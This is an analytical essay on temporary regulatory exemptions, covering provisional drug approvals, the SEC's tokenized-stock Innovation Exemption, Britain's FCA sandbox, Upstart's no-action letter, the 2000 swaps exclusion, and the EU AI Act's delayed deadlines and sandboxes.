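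High prices make the dispute worse. Aduhelm initially cost $56,000 a year, and Elevidys cost $3.2 million per patient. The insurer Independence Blue Cross announced that it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months. This avoids paying for useless drugs but also denies patients the useful ones. MACPAC, an advisory body on Medicaid, has recommended a more promising approach, in which companies pay the programme larger rebates until they confirm a drug's benefit. A company with a good drug would then have a reason to finish its trial quickly, and patients would not have to wait for the result.

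Despite the dispute over provisional approval, the patients, companies and insurers whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues asked all rejected approving drugs on safety evidence alone. Insurers might not have to cover such drugs, in which case only people who could pay for them would get them. Companies would also have little reason to find out whether the drugs worked.

### Europe and Japan

The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. As in the United States, the justification is unmet need. The drug must be for a life-threatening or seriously debilitating disease, a rare disease or a public health emergency, and the benefit of having it immediately must outweigh the risk from the missing data. The main difference is that a conditional authorisation lasts one year, so the company has to apply for renewal and regulators have to review the evidence again, whereas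 an American accelerated approval continues until it is withdrawn.

Annual renewal does not guarantee strict decisions. In the scheme's first ten years, the EU granted 30 conditional authorisations and revoked none. But the EU acted sooner than the FDA on Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease. After a confirmatory trial failed, the European Commission decided in 2024 to revoke the drug's authorisation, although a lawsuit by the company delayed this for some months. The FDA refused to convert its own approval to a full one but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, it asked the maker to withdraw Ocaliva.

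Japan's route for regenerative products, which include cell and gene therapies, comes much closer to treating novelty as a reason for leniency. Under a law that took effect in 2014, a company can get conditional approval for up to seven years if its product appears safe and is likely to work. The route is justified on the grounds that living cells vary between batches and patients, which makes conventional trials difficult. Unmet need is not the formal test, and an ordinary pill for the same disease could not use this route however badly patients needed it.

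Two early approvals ended in failure. In 2015, Japan approved HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure, after a trial with seven patients. Almost nine years later, a government panel concluded that follow-up data did not show the patch worked. Japan also conditionally approved Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by poor circulation, in 2019. Its maker, AnGes, withdrew its application for full approval in 2024 because a later study had not reproduced the earlier results.

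In 2026, Japan nevertheless granted conditional approval to two treatments that use cells grown from reprogrammed adult cells: Amchepry, for Parkinson's disease, and ReHeart, for severe heart failure. Their main trials had seven and eight patients respectively, and neither had a placebo group. Of the six Parkinson's patients researchers could assess for benefit, four moved better when off their usual medication. That is encouraging, but people who have had brain surgery and hope to improve may do better for a while even if the cells have no effect. If the follow-up studies also lack a good comparison group, seven years may not be enough to establish whether the treatments work.

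Regulators can reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Japan conditionally approved Elevidys for young children in 2025, and the European Medicines Agency recommended refusing it a few months later.

### Therapies made for one patient

In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose inherited disease let toxic ammonia build up in his blood. Scientists had spent about six months making a gene-editing drug for his particular mutation. Nobody could run a normal trial of it because there might never be a second patient to treat.

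In November 2025, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, then FDA leaders, proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for such treatments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agency issued draft guidance in February 2026. The developer has to identify the specific biological cause of the disease, aim the treatment at it and know how the disease progresses without treatment. It must then confirm that the treatment reached its target, for example that it corrected the gene, and show that the patient got better. After successes in several patients, each given a slightly different version of the treatment, the FDA could approve the underlying method for others. The developer would have to keep monitoring patients to see whether the benefit lasts and whether unintended edits cause harm.

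Regulators accept different evidence partly because these diseases are often severe and untreatable, but mainly because the usual test does not suit the product. Unlike a cancer drug with accelerated approval, a treatment for one person may never get a confirmatory trial.

A plausible mechanism is weak evidence by itself. The amyloid antibodies and Sarepta's dystrophin drugs both had one. The requirement that patients improve therefore matters most. Improvement can be convincing evidence when untreated patients almost always get worse, because a lasting recovery is then hard to explain except by the treatment, but it is much less convincing when the disease varies widely or sometimes improves on its own.

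Harms that appear slowly are a harder problem. A gene edit in the wrong place might cause cancer years later, and if every patient has a different version of the drug, investigators may struggle to tell whether one patient's cancer means the others are at risk. Tazverik's risk became clear because 318 people took the same drug in a trial with a control group.

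## Temporary exemptions for financial products

On 17 September 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, exempted a new way to buy shares in companies such as Apple from several of its central rules for five years. It called this the "Innovation Exemption". Regulators approve some medicines provisionally because patients urgently need them. There is no such urgent need for a new way to buy shares, so the case for this exemption depends much more on novelty.

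### What the Innovation Exemption lifts

A tokenized stock is a share whose ownership record sits at least partly on a crypto network, a shared database that many computers maintain without a central authority. Legal 500's *A New Era For Trading In Tokenized Stock* (2026) explains that the exemption is effectively limited to shares that trade on a national exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange. Options, warrants, and tokens that only track a share's price don't qualify.

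A business that brings together buyers and sellers of shares normally has to register as a national exchange or follow the rules for alternative trading systems. A "tokenized securities venue" that meets the SEC's conditions doesn't have to do either. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) adds that most of Regulation NMS, the rules that link American stock markets, doesn't apply to these venues. Laws against fraud and market manipulation still apply.

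A second exemption covers firms that use their own money to supply a venue with tokenized shares. A firm whose regular business is buying and selling securities for itself generally has to register as a dealer and join FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. The SEC doesn't think supplying shares to a venue makes a firm a dealer, so the exemption is for firms that also do things dealers do, such as quoting prices to customers.

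Customers lose some protection under the exemption. The first venue to use it, OKXICE (2026), tells them in its public notice that the SEC will not review unfair refusals to let someone trade.

### Why exchange rules fit these venues badly

On an ordinary exchange, buyers and sellers post competing offers. The new venues use automated market makers, programs that set the price by a formula based on the assets in a pool. In the simplest version, the number of shares in the pool multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same after each trade, apart from fees.

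Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokenized shares and $100,000 in stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to be worth a dollar each. The starting price is $100 a share, and the number of shares multiplied by the number of dollars is 100 million. A customer who takes out 10 shares must add enough stablecoins to keep that product at 100 million. With 990 shares left, the pool must hold 100,000,000 ÷ 990 = $101,010. The customer therefore pays $1,010, or about $101 a share, and the price for the next buyer is about $102.

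Regulation NMS generally stops a venue from completing a trade at a worse price than one on offer at another market. The rule depends on every market having visible quotations to compare. A pool has only a formula, so applying the rule could mean redesigning the product. The pool is novel in the sense that rules for it are missing, and the SEC's argument on this point is sound. But the rule exists to protect people like the customer in the example, who paid $101 for a share that might have been on sale elsewhere for $100. The customer wouldn't get the extra dollar back, even though other traders would soon sell shares to the pool and bring its price back down.

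A pool can also expose customers to a kind of queue-jumping. SIFMA, the trade association for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers, warned about this in a letter to the agency. SIFMA (2026) described how bots, or the operators who process a blockchain's transactions, can change the order of trades or insert their own. In the example, a bot could see the customer's order coming and buy first:

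| Step | Shares in pool | Dollars in pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100,000 | |
| Bot buys 10 shares | 990 | 101,010 | Bot pays $1,010 |
| Customer buys 10 shares | 980 | 102,041 | Customer pays $1,031 |
| Bot sells 10 shares | 990 | 101,010 | Bot receives $1,031 |

The bot makes about $21, the amount the customer overpaid. SIFMA distinguished features that every automated market maker needs, such as paired assets, from choices that developers could change to suit securities law. If SIFMA is right, automated market makers fit securities law poorly partly because of how developers built the first versions, and the SEC could have asked them to build different ones.

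### How the conditions work

A venue doesn't have to apply for the exemption. According to *Plan B Is Already Operational*, a newsletter by crypto research regulation lab (2026), it publishes a notice on its website at least 30 days before it opens and tells the SEC within one business day. American chemicals law before 2016 also let firms go ahead by default, but the EPA first had 90 days to examine each notice.

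The SEC limits how many stocks a venue may offer and how much of each may trade. The limits depend on which of two tiers a stock belongs to, and the newsletter puts the numbers of stocks at 75 and 250. It is unclear how much exposure these caps allow. In October, SIFMA's *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026) asked how the volume limits apply across venues and to the market as a whole. If each venue had its own allowance, ten venues could handle ten times as much trading as one.

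The caps may also distort what the SEC learns. People who fund a pool earn fees from trading, so limits on trading give them less reason to fund a large one. If the pool in the example were ten times bigger, the customer would pay about 0.1% above the starting price rather than 1%. A capped trial could therefore make these venues look worse than they would be at full size. It could also make them look more harmless. Commissioner Hester Peirce hopes to observe how the new venues interact with traditional markets, according to WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026), but very small volumes might have no visible effect on those markets.

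To help the SEC and others learn, venues must publish machine-readable data on trades and pools shortly after each trade, and keep records for the agency. The US government asked for much less when it exempted self-driving vehicles. The trading data should show whether customers got worse prices than they would have on an exchange, though not whether they understood what they were buying.

Several other conditions limit the risks. If a stock's main exchange halts trading, the venue must stop trading the token too. A venue may not lend customers money to buy tokenized stocks, so they cannot end up owing it more than they invested. The SEC also requires tokens to carry the same rights as ordinary shares, according to the agency announcement reprinted in *SEC Issues “Innovation Exemption” to Facilitate the Trading of Tokenized NMS Stock* (Mark, 2026). The venue's code must be public and run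 on a blockchain that anyone can use, although the venue must control who trades.

The final version of the exemption includes tokens made without the consent of the company that issued the shares. The venue must notify that company beforehand and can't offer the token if the company objects in time. In February 2026, Peirce and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had described trading in tokens that the issuer sponsored, but Ledger Insights' *SEC tokenized stock exemption to cover DeFi trading of third party tokens* (2026) reported that the agency might also include tokens made without the issuer's consent.

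### What happens after five years

Both exemptions expire on 17 September 2031, though the SEC can change them sooner. It set a shorter limit in May 2026, when it let the crypto company Paxos run a settlement system with some requirements lifted for at most 18 months (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Grants Temporary Exemptive Order for Clearing Agency Registration*, 2026).

An expiry date is useful because the ordinary rules return unless someone makes a case for keeping the exemption. But by 2031, customers and firms may depend on the new venues, as Collingridge would have predicted. SIFMA makes a similar point about the start of the period, when design choices will shape the market long before any permanent rules exist.

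Commissioner Mark Uyeda defended the exemption by pointing out that money market funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds also developed under exemptions. These precedents suggest that exempted products can succeed, but also that exemptions can last for decades. The first American exchange-traded fund opened in 1993, and the SEC exempted such funds one by one until it adopted a general rule in 2019. Money market funds got their own rule in 1983. In 2008, one of the oldest could no longer pay investors a full dollar per share, and the Treasury had to guarantee the others to stop a run.

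### The first venues

OKXICE, the first venue to use an exemption for innovators, is a joint venture between the crypto exchange OKX and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. Intercontinental Exchange, one of the most established companies in the business, owns half of the venture. OKXICE filed its notice on 4 October, so it could not open before early November. It plans to admit ordinary investors as well as institutions.

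Three firms had filed venue notices by 24 October. EconoTimes' *SEC Exemption Leaves Tokenized-Stock Ledger Eligibility Unsettled* (2026) reported that the SEC's list of filers does not confirm that any of them qualifies. Two had named networks, Canton and Kronos X Public, but nobody had established whether these met the agency's standards for a public blockchain. The SEC can punish a venue that breaks the conditions, but it may find out only after customers have started trading.

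By 15 October, nine companies had objected to the tokenization of their shares on OKXICE (Faridi, 2026, *CoreWeave, Broadcom, Verizon, Others Object To Tokenized Share Trading On OKXICE*). Eight of them were among the 63 whose shares OKXICE had planned to offer, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять американських компаній виступили проти токенізації своїх акцій на платформі OKXICE* (2026). One objector, Applied Optoelectronics, told The Wall Street Journal that it didn't know how tokens would affect the price and volatility of its shares, and that investors might wrongly assume it had approved them.

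An objection binds only the venue that receives it, so a company may have to object again whenever a new venue opens. SIFMA wants the SEC to require an issuer's consent, or at least to let a company opt out everywhere at once. Legal 500 says it is unclear whether much trading will occur under the current conditions. If there is little trading, the experiment will be safe but uninformative.

### Whether a tokenized share needs different rules

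The securities industry had opposed broad relief well before the SEC acted. SIFMA's *Tokenized Securities Markets Require Strong Investor Protections, Not Broad Exemptive Relief* argued that regulation should depend on a product's economic characteristics rather than its technology. Buyers of a tokenized share with the same votes and dividends as an ordinary share should therefore get the same protection. An earlier letter, SIFMA's *Requests for Exemptive Relief from the Federal Securities Laws for Tokenized Securities* (2025), warned of parallel markets with unequal rules for identical assets. Citadel Securities' *Tokenized U.S. Equity Securities & DeFi Trading Protocols* (2025) also opposed broad exemptions from the definitions of exchange and dealer. Citadel Securities, which calls itself the country's leading market maker, has an interest in whether new competitors must register, though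 that doesn't make its argument wrong.

The crypto industry also argues from what its products do. Galaxy Digital (2026), a crypto firm, argued that certain automated market makers don't run an exchange in the legal sense, and that the people who fund them aren't dealers. It thought these market makers didn't legally need an exemption. Blockchain Association's *Letter in Response to Citadel Securities* conceded that a tokenized-stock platform could fall under the law if someone actually runs a trading venue, but objected to treating software components as intermediaries.

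That reply works better for software that nobody controls than for OKXICE. The joint venture has a board, checks customers' identities, decides who may trade, and has administrative control over its code. It is running a trading venue by any ordinary meaning. If it deserves lighter rules, that must be because the existing ones fit badly or because the trial is small.

The SEC's decisions help separate these reasons. In March 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* allowed shares to trade on Nasdaq in tokenized form. PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Greenlights Tokenized Stock Trading* reports that Nasdaq's market surveillance and order rules apply to tokenized and ordinary shares alike. Tokens can therefore trade under the usual rules, and only the pricing formula doesn't fit.

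Small scale could have justified an exemption too. Since 1934, the SEC has been able to exempt an exchange from registration because it handles few trades, whatever technology it uses. But such an exchange has to apply, and the commissioners have to decide that registration is unnecessary. A tokenized securities venue only has to file a notice, and it seems to get this easier route because it is new.

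Peirce has a more practical argument. CryptoSlate's *SEC considers crypto exemption to streamline tokenized securities trading* quotes her on a "chicken-and-egg problem", in which firms stay out because there are few tokenized securities and few places to trade them. An exemption could help the market start, but this argument gives little guidance on which protections customers can do without.

### Small offerings of crypto assets

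In August 2026, the SEC proposed different exemptions for people who sell new crypto assets to raise money. Anyone who offers securities to the public normally has to register the offering and publish detailed information about it. One exemption would allow offerings of up to $5 million over four years, and another up to $75 million every 12 months, according to the proposal's abstract as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *SEC Lets Exchange Trade Real Stocks as Digital Tokens*.

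The idea goes back to a "safe harbour" that Peirce proposed in February 2020. Some crypto networks might not need securities regulation once many independent people ran them. She worried that developers had to distribute tokens to reach that stage, and that doing so could itself be an illegal offering. She suggested letting developers distribute tokens for three years without registering if they published certain information. Her plan did not limit how much money they could raise. The 2026 proposal does, so a fraudulent or failed project under the first exemption could cost investors at most $5 million.

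Novelty only partly explains the proposed crypto exemptions, because the SEC already accepts lighter rules for small offerings of all kinds. Without a full registration, an ordinary business such as a bakery can raise up to $5 million a year through crowdfunding, or up to $75 million a year under another exemption called Regulation A. The crypto exemptions have their own conditions, but the amounts are similar.

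The SEC is collecting comments on the offering rules before they take effect, but the Innovation Exemption took effect immediately, with comments to follow. Atkins presented the exemption as an interim step after a crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, failed in the Senate two days earlier by 49 votes to 50.

### The British sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. Unlike the Innovation Exemption, it admits firms one at a time. Regulators in dozens of countries have copied it, and some now run sandboxes for AI.

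To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm has to show that its product is for the British financial market, could benefit consumers, needs a sandbox test and is ready for one. The product must also be a "genuine innovation", so novelty is a formal condition of entry. The FCA counts it as a good sign if few or no comparable products are on the market. The novelty condition applies to the product rather than the company, and the first group of firms included the banks HSBC and Lloyds.

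The FCA and the firm agree how many customers will take part, how long the test will last (typically about six months) and what the firm will measure. A firm without a licence can get one that covers only the test. The FCA can also explain how its rules apply, waive or change some of its own rules, or promise not to take disciplinary action if the firm keeps to the agreed terms. It can't waive Acts of Parliament, and the promise doesn't stop customers from suing.

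Some firms faced stricter conditions in the sandbox than they would have outside it. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017) reports that firms using digital currencies to send money abroad had to guarantee the sums and refund customers if any money went missing. Human advisers checked the recommendations of automated financial advice services. These conditions limit the harm to each customer, which a cap on the number of customers does not do.

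Each firm needs an exit plan before it starts testing, so that it can stop without leaving customers stranded. At the end, it sends the FCA a report on the results. It can then change the product, give it up, or apply to have the restrictions on its licence removed. Leaving the sandbox successfully doesn't exempt a firm from the ordinary rules.

The FCA received 146 applications in the first year and accepted 50. About 90% of the firms in the first group that completed their tests went on to prepare a wider launch. This figure excludes firms that dropped out of testing, and it doesn't measure whether the products were good.

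### What the sandbox did for firms and customers

The best-known study of the British sandbox comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that financial technology firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the following two years than firms that did not, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

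The FCA picks promising firms, which might have attracted investors anyway. To account for this, Cornelli and colleagues compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered, and firms in earlier groups with firms that entered later. The second comparison is more convincing because the FCA had chosen both sets of firms, and the later ones show what happened to chosen firms before they entered. The results were similar.

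The effect was larger for small and young firms, which investors find hard to judge. Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped by giving investors information about firms and by reducing the cost and uncertainty of regulation.

The amount a firm raises from investors is a poor measure of how its customers fared, because it might attract capital by selling a useful product or by finding a profitable way to mislead people. The study didn't measure whether customers paid less, lost savings, complained more or bought products that suited them. It also doesn't show whether the FCA learned enough to write better rules.

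Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, criticise sandboxes for "riskwashing", or making risky products look safer by associating them with a regulator. The British results fit this criticism as well as they fit the favourable explanation. Investors who put more money into a firm because the FCA admitted it may have learned something true about the firm, or they may have mistaken permission to run a test for approval of the product. Telling these apart would require comparing how the products later performed, which the funding figures don't measure.

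The disclaimers in OKXICE's notice address this problem. The venue must tell customers that it isn't registered and that the SEC hasn't judged the accuracy of its statements. Customers may not read these warnings, especially when the owner of the New York Stock Exchange is a partner.

### Upstart's no-action letter

A regulator can also exempt a firm informally, without changing the law, through a no-action letter. In the letter, the regulator's staff say they don't intend to take or recommend enforcement action if the firm behaves as it has described. In September 2026, staff at the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, extended this treatment from one crypto wallet company, Phantom, to all software providers that meet certain conditions (Morrison Foerster, *MoFo's Financial Markets & Innovation*, 2026).

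These letters can support large projects. The Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of American share ownership, received one in December 2025 for a pilot of tokenized securities. The exchange 24X bases its rules for tokenized trading on that pilot, according to a notice published by the SEC (2026). The pilot ends three years after launch, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Rolls Out Tokenized Stock Trading in Bold Digital Pilot*.

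In 2017, the lender Upstart received the first no-action letter issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Upstart assessed borrowers with a machine-learning model that considered their education and employment as well as their credit history. This could help people who had borrowed little before, but it could also lead to illegal discrimination if, for instance, a borrower's college acted as a proxy for race. The CFPB's staff said they did not currently intend to take action under the main law against discrimination in lending, and Upstart agreed to test its model and share the results.

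The bureau published some of the test results in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and charged 16% lower interest rates on average. The tests found no differences between racial groups, sexes or ages that required further analysis under the agreed plan. The results are useful, although Upstart ran the tests itself, and the public would probably not have had them without the letter.

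In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, requested loan quotes from Upstart for imaginary applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. The comparison showed that an applicant's college could matter a great deal, though a few invented applicants can't show how the model treated real borrowers overall. Upstart then agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending. The firm later reported that Black applicants were less likely to be approved and suggested an alternative model, but it and Upstart never agreed on whether the alternative would work well enough.

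The CFPB renewed Upstart's no-action letter in November 2020 for three years. In June 2022, it ended the letter early at Upstart's request, because the company wanted to change its model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes. A no-action letter covers a product as the firm described it, so it suits a machine learning model that the firm keeps improving much less than a product that stays the same. Upstart could also give up the letter as soon as the conditions became inconvenient, and it continued lending afterward.

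By then, the CFPB had turned against the whole programme. In May 2022 it concluded that its no-action letters and sandbox had been ineffective, and that some firms had publicly claimed benefits the bureau had expressly not given them. The bureau thus came close to reporting riskwashing in its own programme.

### The exclusion of swaps in 2000

In December 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which indefinitely excluded most privately negotiated swaps from regulation. In a swap, two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. A company with a variable-rate loan might agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the variable one to protect itself if rates rise.

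The lack of clear rules for swaps was a real problem for supporters of the exemptions. American law generally required futures, which are similar contracts, to trade on a regulated exchange. If a court decided that a swap was a kind of future, the contract might be unenforceable. In 1993, the CFTC addressed this by exempting swaps that met certain conditions. In 1998, its chair, Brooksley Born, asked whether those conditions were still adequate. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC opposed her, and Congress temporarily stopped her agency from changing the rules.

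Novelty was a weak reason for the exclusion by then. IBM and the World Bank had made an early swap in 1981, and by the end of 2000, privately negotiated derivatives covered about $95 trillion of underlying assets and debts. Regulators had almost twenty years of experience with the basic product. The committee of senior officials that recommended the exclusion in 1999 argued instead that the parties were sophisticated, financial prices were hard to manipulate, contracts needed legal certainty, and business might move abroad.

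The law followed these reasons. It excluded swaps between banks, large companies and other "eligible" parties, but not the same swaps with ordinary consumers. It also didn't exclude swaps on farm products, partly because a trader might be able to corner the supply of a crop. Novelty doesn't explain either distinction, because a wheat swap was no more familiar than an interest rate swap.

Stout (2011) argues in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* that courts had for centuries refused to enforce purely speculative bets on prices, and that Congress removed this restraint. In her account, swaps were a new form of a familiar activity, and the law already had a rule for them.

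In a credit default swap, one party pays another to cover its losses if a borrower defaults. Banks had developed these contracts only in the 1990s, and nobody had seen how they would perform in a severe recession. Congress gave them the same permanent exemption as older, better-understood swaps.

The market for credit default swaps grew from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis. The insurer AIG had sold protection on mortgage investments without setting aside enough money to pay claims. When the investments lost value, the government committed more than $180 billion to keep AIG from failing. The commission called the 2000 law a key turning point toward the crisis. But bad mortgages would have caused large losses anyway, and AIG had a federal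 supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which failed to see the danger in time.

A five-year limit like the one on the Innovation Exemption would have forced Congress to reconsider the exclusion in December 2005. Credit default swaps were growing quickly and had not yet caused a disaster, so the industry could have pointed to five good years and asked for a renewal. An expiry date would have helped only if someone had also been collecting data on who owed what to whom, which the law did not require. In 2010 Congress repealed most of the exclusion and required firms to report their swaps and to put many standard ones through clearing houses, which collect money in advance to cover defaults.

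## Pilots, grace periods and preview releases of AI systems

When Congress excluded swaps from regulation in 2000, it set no end date. The European Union's AI Act instead gives firms temporary relief by setting a date for each group of rules to take effect. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main requirements for high-risk systems were due two and three years later. In July 2026, the EU postponed the first deadline by 16 months and the second by 12.

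### The dates in force after the Omnibus

Under the Act, an AI system can be "high-risk" because of its use or because it keeps a regulated product safe. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists the existing product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. General-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules.

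*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk requirements would have applied.

| Rule | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
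| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
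| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Which delays rest on missing standards

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, for example that a system must be accurate enough for its purpose. Harmonised standards are meant to turn these terms into procedures an engineer can follow, and a firm that follows the standards is presumed by law to comply. Without them, each firm has to decide for itself how much accuracy is enough, and the authorities may disagree.

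The standards are more than a year late. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission asked two standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

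The Digital Omnibus cites delays in technical standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk requirements, along with governments' slowness in setting up the authorities meant to enforce them. Both are failures of preparation that don't depend on the product, so a hiring program that employers have used for ten years gets the same delay as one invented last month.

The other delays had different reasons. Firms already selling systems that generate text or images got four extra months to mark the output so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 got two years to comply, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reports, because they were released before the rules applied.

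General-purpose models, the EU's newest category of AI, are also the best evidence that missing standards don't have to delay a rule, even though they delayed the rules for hiring software. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply since August 2025, although the Commission had not even requested standards for the models by October 2026. The EU used a voluntary code of practice instead, which is a weaker substitute because following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission also could not fine these developers until August 2026.

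In November 2025, the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that support was available, and to Annex I systems twelve months after, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers dropped this link and made the latest dates the fixed start dates. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that support was available, the Annex III rules would have applied in July 2027 under the proposal, but under the final law they still wait until December. Fixed dates give firms certainty and prevent anyone from prolonging the delay by finishing the standards slowly, but the delay can now continue after the lack of standards no longer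 justifies it.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU has only postponed the problem. She considers the high-risk requirements excessive, and delaying them does not make them lighter. Someone who thinks the requirements are sensible could also object to the delay, because people whom a faulty system turns down for a job will not benefit from them until at least December 2027.

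### One system's obligations by date

Suppose a firm began selling software on 1 March 2026 that ranks job applicants and drafts letters to them. Hiring is an Annex III use, so the software is high-risk. Its main obligations would be:

| Date | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2026, first sale | Obey the bans already in force, such as the one on inferring people's emotions at work |
| 2 December 2026 | Mark the letters as AI-generated, in a form that machines can read |
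| 2 December 2027 | Nothing new, if the design stays the same |
| June 2028, when it replaces the ranking method | Meet all the high-risk requirements for the new version |
| 2 August 2030 | Meet them for any version intended for public authorities, even if the design has not changed |

A competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 must meet every high-risk requirement from its first sale. It must manage risks, check its training data, keep technical records, and let a person oversee the results. The older product can stay on sale without meeting these requirements as long as its design does not change significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities.

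The exemption covers a design rather than individual copies. Under the Omnibus, a firm that has lawfully put one unit on the market before the deadline can go on selling others of the same type and model. So a firm could sell a single copy on 1 December 2027 and ten thousand afterwards. It would also have good reason to finish any major redesign before the deadline and avoid one later, even if that would make the rankings fairer. Upstart gave up its no-action letter because it wanted to keep changing its lending model. Under the AI Act, a firm in that position might stop improving its model instead.

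This part of the Act favours old products over new ones, as American chemicals law did. This is the opposite of an exemption for novelty, although both leave some products unexamined.

The grace periods can also interfere with each other. If the hiring software uses a general-purpose model released in June 2025, the model's developer has until August 2027 to give firms building on the model the technical information the Act requires. The hiring firm may need this information earlier to prepare a redesign.

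### What each pilot waives

The EU also lets firms test AI systems before they meet all the rules. Two American states take a similar approach, as would a bill in Congress. Most of these programmes borrow from the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016, but they differ widely in what they waive.

| Programme | What it relaxes | Who decides | How long it lasts | Reporting | Status |
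|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Fines | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | As agreed in each plan | Exit report on each project; public annual report by the authority | Due by August 2027; Spain's opened in 2025 |
| EU real-world tests outside sandboxes | High-risk requirements during the test | A national market surveillance authority | 6 months, plus 6 | Test plan, registration, serious incidents | In force since August 2026 |
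| EU research exemption | The whole Act | The developer, in the first instance | Until sale or use; no limit for purely scientific systems | None | In force since February 2025 |
| Utah | State rules or penalties named in an agreement | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | 12 months, plus 12 | As the agreement requires | Extended in 2025 until July 2027 |
| Texas | State rules named in the approval | Department of Information Resources, with the agency concerned | 36 months, or longer for good cause | Quarterly | In force since January 2026 |
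| SANDBOX Act | Federal regulations | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Harmful incidents within 72 hours | Bill, introduced in September 2025 |

### The European sandboxes and the research exemption

In an EU sandbox, a firm tests an "innovative" system under supervision, following a plan agreed with the authority. The amended text of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, waives little. If the firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine it for breaking the Act. It remains liable to anyone it harms, and the authority can suspend the test if nothing else would reduce a serious risk.

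The firm also benefits at the end of the test, when the authority writes an exit report that the bodies later checking the system's compliance must take "positively into account". This is sensible if the test was demanding, but if it was not, a lenient authority's opinion will count in the product's favour in every EU country. Marcelin (2026) warns in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that firms may deliberately choose the least strict sandbox. According to the European Commission's *Article 58* page on the Act, the Commission is supposed to prevent this with common rules on admission, participation and exit. It published draft rules in December 2025.

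Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, no firm can be fined for breaking the Annex III requirements until December 2027, so a promise not to fine firms in a sandbox gives them little protection before then. A country that opens its sandbox on 2 August 2027, the last permitted day, will have only four months to help firms prepare before the rules apply, which is too short to complete a six-month test.

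Most governments were slow to set up sandboxes. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working sandbox and 16 of the 27 member states had announced no plans for one. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that critics doubt the sandboxes will be effective.

Spain's sandbox, which took in 12 high-risk systems, has produced the main European result so far. In December 2025 the Spanish authority used what it had learned to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines help firms outside the sandbox, especially while the standards are missing, but they do not show whether the 12 systems treated people well. The public may not find out from the exit reports either, because an authority can publish one only if the firm agrees.

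A firm can also test a high-risk system on real people without entering a sandbox. It must send the authority a plan stating where, on whom and for how long it will run the test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval. The 1938 American drug law had the same default, but for sales rather than trials. The time limit and the duty to describe the test population make the default easier to defend here, though the Act sets no maximum number of people. The Omnibus extended these tests from Annex III uses to many regulated products, and let countries allow them for others, such as vehicles and machinery.

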